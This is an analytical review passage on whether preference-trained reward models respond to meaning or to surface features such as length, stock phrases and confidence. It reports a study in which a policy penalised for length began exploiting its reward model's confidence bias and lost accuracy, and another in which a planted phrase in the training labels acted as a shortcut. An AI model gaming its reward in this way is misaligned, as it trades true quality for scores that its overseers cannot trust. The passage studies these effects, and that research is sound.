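A reward model that judges how well a reply answers a question has to take the question into account. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this by deleting the question from the input to mathematics reward models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, a reward model picked the best of a language model's 16 solutions to each problem. Averaged over four sets of problems, its picks were correct 66.5% of the time when it saw the problem and 66.1% when it didn't. The language model on its own scored 64.4%, so most of the gain remained without the question.

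All 16 solutions were attempts at the same problem, and a worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers, so many mistakes are visible without the question. This is an alternative to the critic's reading, which is that the reward model checks whether a solution looks like a good one, whatever the problem was. Another of Xu and colleagues' results supports the alternative. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores more than deleting the question did, especially on grade-school problems. If the model ignored the question, changing its numbers would not have affected the scores. The experiment is only indirect evidence about comparisons, because these reward models had also learned from labels that marked solutions as correct or incorrect.

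Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested general-purpose reward models, including several trained on comparisons. They scored each reply under its own prompt and under four other prompts drawn at random. A comparison-trained model with 0.6 billion parameters scored the reply higher under its own prompt 99% of the time, with an average difference of 2.8 standard deviations of the original scores. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on ratings, the figure was 94%.

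Comparisons don't directly teach a reward model to score a reply higher with the right prompt than with a wrong one, because both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores can't explain the difference either. If the right and wrong prompts come from the same set, the constant should be higher for the wrong prompt about as often as for the right one. The model must have learned that replies should fit their prompts, either in pretraining or from comparisons in which the rejected reply fitted less well.

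Random prompts are an easy test, however, because a reply about eggs shares words with a question about eggs, and the critic can fairly call that a pattern in form. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead used prompts that asked for something different on a related subject, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's average penalty fell to 1.75 standard deviations. That penalty is still large, which suggests the model responds to more than the general subject.

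They also replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction. With the real prompts, the reward models' average scores for each prompt correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. With the generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. So most of the agreement about which prompts had received good replies depended on giving the models the real prompts, although the generic instruction may also have made their scores less reliable because they rarely receive such instructions.

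A finer test in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave a worse result. The researchers had a language model write two longer versions of good replies, one that kept to the question and one that drifted slightly off topic while staying polite and fluent. Their standard reward model, built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and trained on 70,000 comparisons, preferred the on-topic version exactly half the time. Human raters might also have overlooked such slight drift, in which case their labels would have done little to train the model to detect it.

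### Length and stock phrases

Lu and colleagues also compared long and short versions of the same replies, which were meant to have the same facts and point of view. Their standard reward model scored the short version higher only 24.6% of the time. Its scores therefore depended on length, or on something that changes with length.

The preference for length could come from the raters. Longer replies often contain more useful material, so raters may reasonably choose them, and a model that learns "longer is better" will apply the rule even where the extra words add nothing. But the preference is not inherent to reward models, and the direction of the effect depends on the data. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that standard reward models for mathematics gave longer solutions lower scores.

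Yang and colleagues then planted a shortcut. They took human comparisons and put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen replies and 20% of the rejected ones. If they did this independently for each reply, only the chosen reply has the phrase in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs, and only the rejected one has it in 4%. In the other 32%, either both replies have it or neither does. A model that always picked the reply with the phrase, and guessed in that 32%, would predict 64 + 16 = 80% of the labels. A standard reward model trained on the original data predicted only 70.6% of choices on new pairs, so the phrase was a better guide to the labels than everything the model normally learns.

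In the test pairs, the phrase was equally common before chosen and rejected replies, at 30%. The standard reward model's accuracy fell to 59.2%. How often must it have followed the phrase? If the researchers again added it independently, exactly one reply has it in 42% of the test pairs. A model that always followed the phrase in those pairs, and otherwise did as well as before, would be right about 62% of the time:

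0.42 × 50% + 0.58 × 70.6% ≈ 62%

The actual score was lower still, so the phrase seems to have overridden the content almost every time it could.

This is the clearest evidence for the critic, because a meaningless string of words was enough to fit the labels and the model stopped responding to much else. But the researchers had deliberately corrupted the data to produce this result. As with the votes for "Sydney", no one could tell from the labels alone why replies with the phrase won. The experiment shows what a reward model does when a shortcut is very reliable, and ordinary comparisons may not contain a shortcut that reliable.

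### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Yang and colleagues designed a training method to avoid such shortcuts. It splits the network's internal state into two parts and lets only one affect the score. Training pushes that part to keep only the information needed to predict the choices, and removes from the other part anything that would help predict them. After training on the data with the planted phrase, the model was right 70.6% of the time on the altered test, only 1.7 percentage points less than a model trained the same way on clean data.

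The labels therefore still contained enough information to rank replies by something other than the phrase, but standard training failed to use it, which is evidence against blaming the labels alone. However, nothing in the new method's loss marks the phrase as irrelevant, so it isn't obvious why the method did not rely on such a good predictor. Testing the method on several other planted shortcuts would be worthwhile.

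Lu and colleagues tried a different remedy, adjusting training according to how well each reply reflects its prompt. Their reward model chose the short version of a reply 48.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected of a model that ignores length. It preferred the version that kept to the question 64.2% of the time. Its accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, though it fell slightly on the safety questions. A good reply to a dangerous request is often a refusal, which reflects the prompt less than a compliant answer does.

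The simplest remedy is to subtract points for length, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how this can go wrong. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and used

adjusted reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ. With λ = 0, the policy's accuracy and confidence stayed about where they had started. Raising λ to 8 had these effects:

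| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that once length earned less reward, the policy began to exploit the reward model's bias toward confidence. This fits the critic's view that scores depend on several surface features, so removing one leaves the others.

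The size of the length penalty may also explain the result. At λ = 8, a reply that is 34 tokens shorter gains 2.72 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 2.72 means that raters would prefer the higher-scoring reply about 94% of the time. The penalty could therefore outweigh a fairly strong preference for the correct answer in the reward model's own score. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened or whether the reward model failed to score the incorrect replies lower.

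Length is also linked to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. Penalising length could therefore favour flattering replies, although flattery did not clearly change in the trivia experiment.

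Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of such remedies and found none with enough evidence to show that the remedy had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. They also prove that no benchmark based on a fixed set of replies can provide this evidence by itself, even if it includes the true quality of every reply. In their proof, the same reward model and remedy can succeed with one starting policy and fail with another, while every benchmark result stays the same. The high scores on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are therefore good evidence of how reward models treat the replies in those benchmarks, but weak evidence of how they treat replies that a policy finds while searching for high rewards.

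### What four extra numbers add

Reward models can fail to use relevant information that is already in a reply. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tested ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's public comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. When they also gave the models four numbers measuring each reply's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal, accuracy rose by 7 to 11 percentage points in every model, and from 72% to 83% in the best one.

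Adding toxicity alone to the best model raised its accuracy to 78%. Adding similarity alone raised it to 77%, length to 75% and the refusal indicator to 74%.

All four numbers come from text the models had already received, so the models had the evidence but failed to extract it or give it the right weight. The critic can argue that a model that needs help to recognise an insult or a refusal barely understands replies. That may be true of these models, but most were small and old, and the researchers updated only a small share of their weights. The toxicity score also indirectly added new human labels, because it came from a program trained on other human judgments.

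The two most useful numbers for predicting preferences, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, are tied more closely to what a reply says than its length is, so the result also doesn't show that crude surface features are enough.

The three-point improvement in accuracy from adding length alone is also surprisingly large, since chosen replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and most pairs differed little in length. On comparisons from the same source, Yang and colleagues reached 70.6% with a standard reward model and 72.3% with their improved one, though both were built on a language model about 16 times as large as Oprea and Bâra's best. The 83% result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

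### Recovering the instruction from the reply

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the intent behind it. Wang and colleagues score replies in a way that sounds similar. Their method, called FLIP, shows a language model only the reply and asks it to infer the instruction that most likely produced it. It then compares the inferred instruction with the real one:

score = 2 × (words in common) / (total words in both instructions)

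If the question is which animal symbolises the United States and the reply is about pandas, for instance, the model may infer a question about China.

FLIP recovers an instruction's wording, but not necessarily its intent. The earlier request, "My landlord is putting the rent up by 20%. What can I say?", had two replies, a list of arguments and an email. From the list, a model might infer "What can I say to my landlord about a 20% rent increase?", which shares eight words with the original and scores 16/25, or 0.64. From the email, it might infer "Write a polite email asking my landlord to reconsider a 20% rent increase", which shares four words and scores 8/26, or 0.31. FLIP would score the list higher even if the user wanted something to send. An inferred instruction that expressed the same intent in entirely different words would score zero.

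The results fit this limitation. The table gives the average accuracy of the 13 small models on four parts of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%.

| Part of the benchmark | Best result from direct judging | FLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the question | 27.3% | 59.6% |
| Factual accuracy | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Following precise instructions | 18.0% | 23.3% |
| Mathematics | 21.2% | 27.2% |

FLIP is good at picking the reply that addresses the question, but hardly better than guessing at picking the true one. A critic would expect this, since even the octopus could learn which questions go with which answers. One could reply that the models were small and that counting words is a crude way to compare instructions. Larger models leave FLIP less room to improve on direct judging. GPT-4.1 scored 73.4% on keeping to the question when judging directly and 75.0% with FLIP. None of these results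 shows what comparisons teach, because Wang and colleagues deliberately used general chat models.

Lu and colleagues proposed a remedy that brings a similar idea into comparison training. They trained a simple decoder to reconstruct a language model's internal representation of the prompt from features of the reply, and used the error to measure how well the reply reflects the prompt's intent. This measure ranked a good reply above a version rewritten to be longer or more flattering in 87.7% of cases. But it ranked the reply that raters had preferred above the one they had rejected in only 48.7% of cases.

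The decoder can therefore be used to identify roughly what the prompt was about, but not which reply people preferred. Both replies in a comparison usually address the prompt, and raters choose between them for other reasons, such as whether an answer is correct. In Bender and Koller's terms, a reader must recover the user's intent and then judge how well each reply serves it. The decoder's task is closer to the first step.

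### Right choices with the wrong reasons

Some reward models write a critique of both replies before choosing one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such critiques with human critiques of the same replies. A flawed critique accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those made by a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge replies. In one example, a model prefers the right answer about the French Revolution because of its structure, but misses the historical errors in the other answer.

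The same researchers found that correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning in mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely than in a choice between two replies. A critic can therefore argue that accuracy on comparisons greatly overstates how well a model understands them.

There are two reasons for caution. The researchers counted a critique as flawed if it missed the main points of the human critique, but there may have been another good reason to choose the same reply. A written critique also may not reveal what determined the model's choice.

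The researchers then rewarded two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, for matching both the human critiques and the human choices. These models chose more accurately than models trained on the choices alone. So part of the problem is that the labels leave out the raters' reasons.

### An experiment with swapped labels

When a reward model's scores depend on a reply's length or on a stock phrase, the cause could be that comparisons cannot teach meaning, but it could also be biased raters, too few comparisons or a weak base model. One way to separate these explanations is to change only the labels and keep the same base model and pairs of replies.

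Developers could train four reward models:

- one on ordinary human labels
- one on randomly shuffled labels
- one on labels from a program that always prefers the longer reply
- one on labels from raters with the time and tools to check each answer

The developers would then test all four models on pairs in which style and content conflict, like those proposed for the octopus. In every pair, the wrong reply would be the longer one. The model trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance, and the one trained on length should usually choose the wrong reply. The most important result would be the accuracy of the model trained on human labels. The developers could also repeat the experiment with more comparisons and a larger base model.

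| Result on the conflicting pairs | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Human labels do no better than length labels, and neither checked labels, more data nor a larger model helps | Comparisons do not teach a learner to use meaning |
| Checked labels help | Raters were biased or hurried |
| More comparisons help | The data were too few |
| A larger base model helps | The small model lacked the necessary knowledge or ability |
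| Ordinary human labels already do well | The labels led the model to use content |

Even the last result would not show how much the reward model had learned from the labels. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) argues that a reward model's scores for new replies depend largely on internal states inherited from the language model. A fifth reward model, in which human labels train only the final layer, would show how well a reward model can score replies with those inherited states unchanged.

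Modrzejewski and Radzikowski have already run parts of this experiment. They trained small reward models on human ratings and, for comparison, trained others after shuffling the average ratings between prompts. When they used each model to select the best 30% of replies from many prompts, the one trained with the correct averages selected more helpful replies than the one trained with shuffled averages in all five runs. They also found that retraining a model with the same settings could change its choice on 15% to 19% of pairs. An experiment with swapped labels would therefore need to train each model several times to distinguish the effect of the labels from chance variation in training.

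*PrivacyAlign* (2026) compares models with and without training on human judgments. The models predicted which of two replies people preferred when an AI agent handled private information. Before this training, several language models were right 43% to 52% of the time on 200 new comparisons. Training added about 30 percentage points, and the best model reached 83%. It also correctly judged whether an individual reply leaked private information 82% of the time, which is harder to explain by a bias toward long or polite replies. Cautious wording may still have helped, though, because there was no model trained on style labels for comparison.

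In the same study, the researchers also improved an untrained model without changing its weights, by giving it people's annotations for the prompt. It became their strongest source of rewards. The model could evidently already read the replies well enough to apply the annotations. It had lacked information about which disclosures people considered acceptable in each situation.
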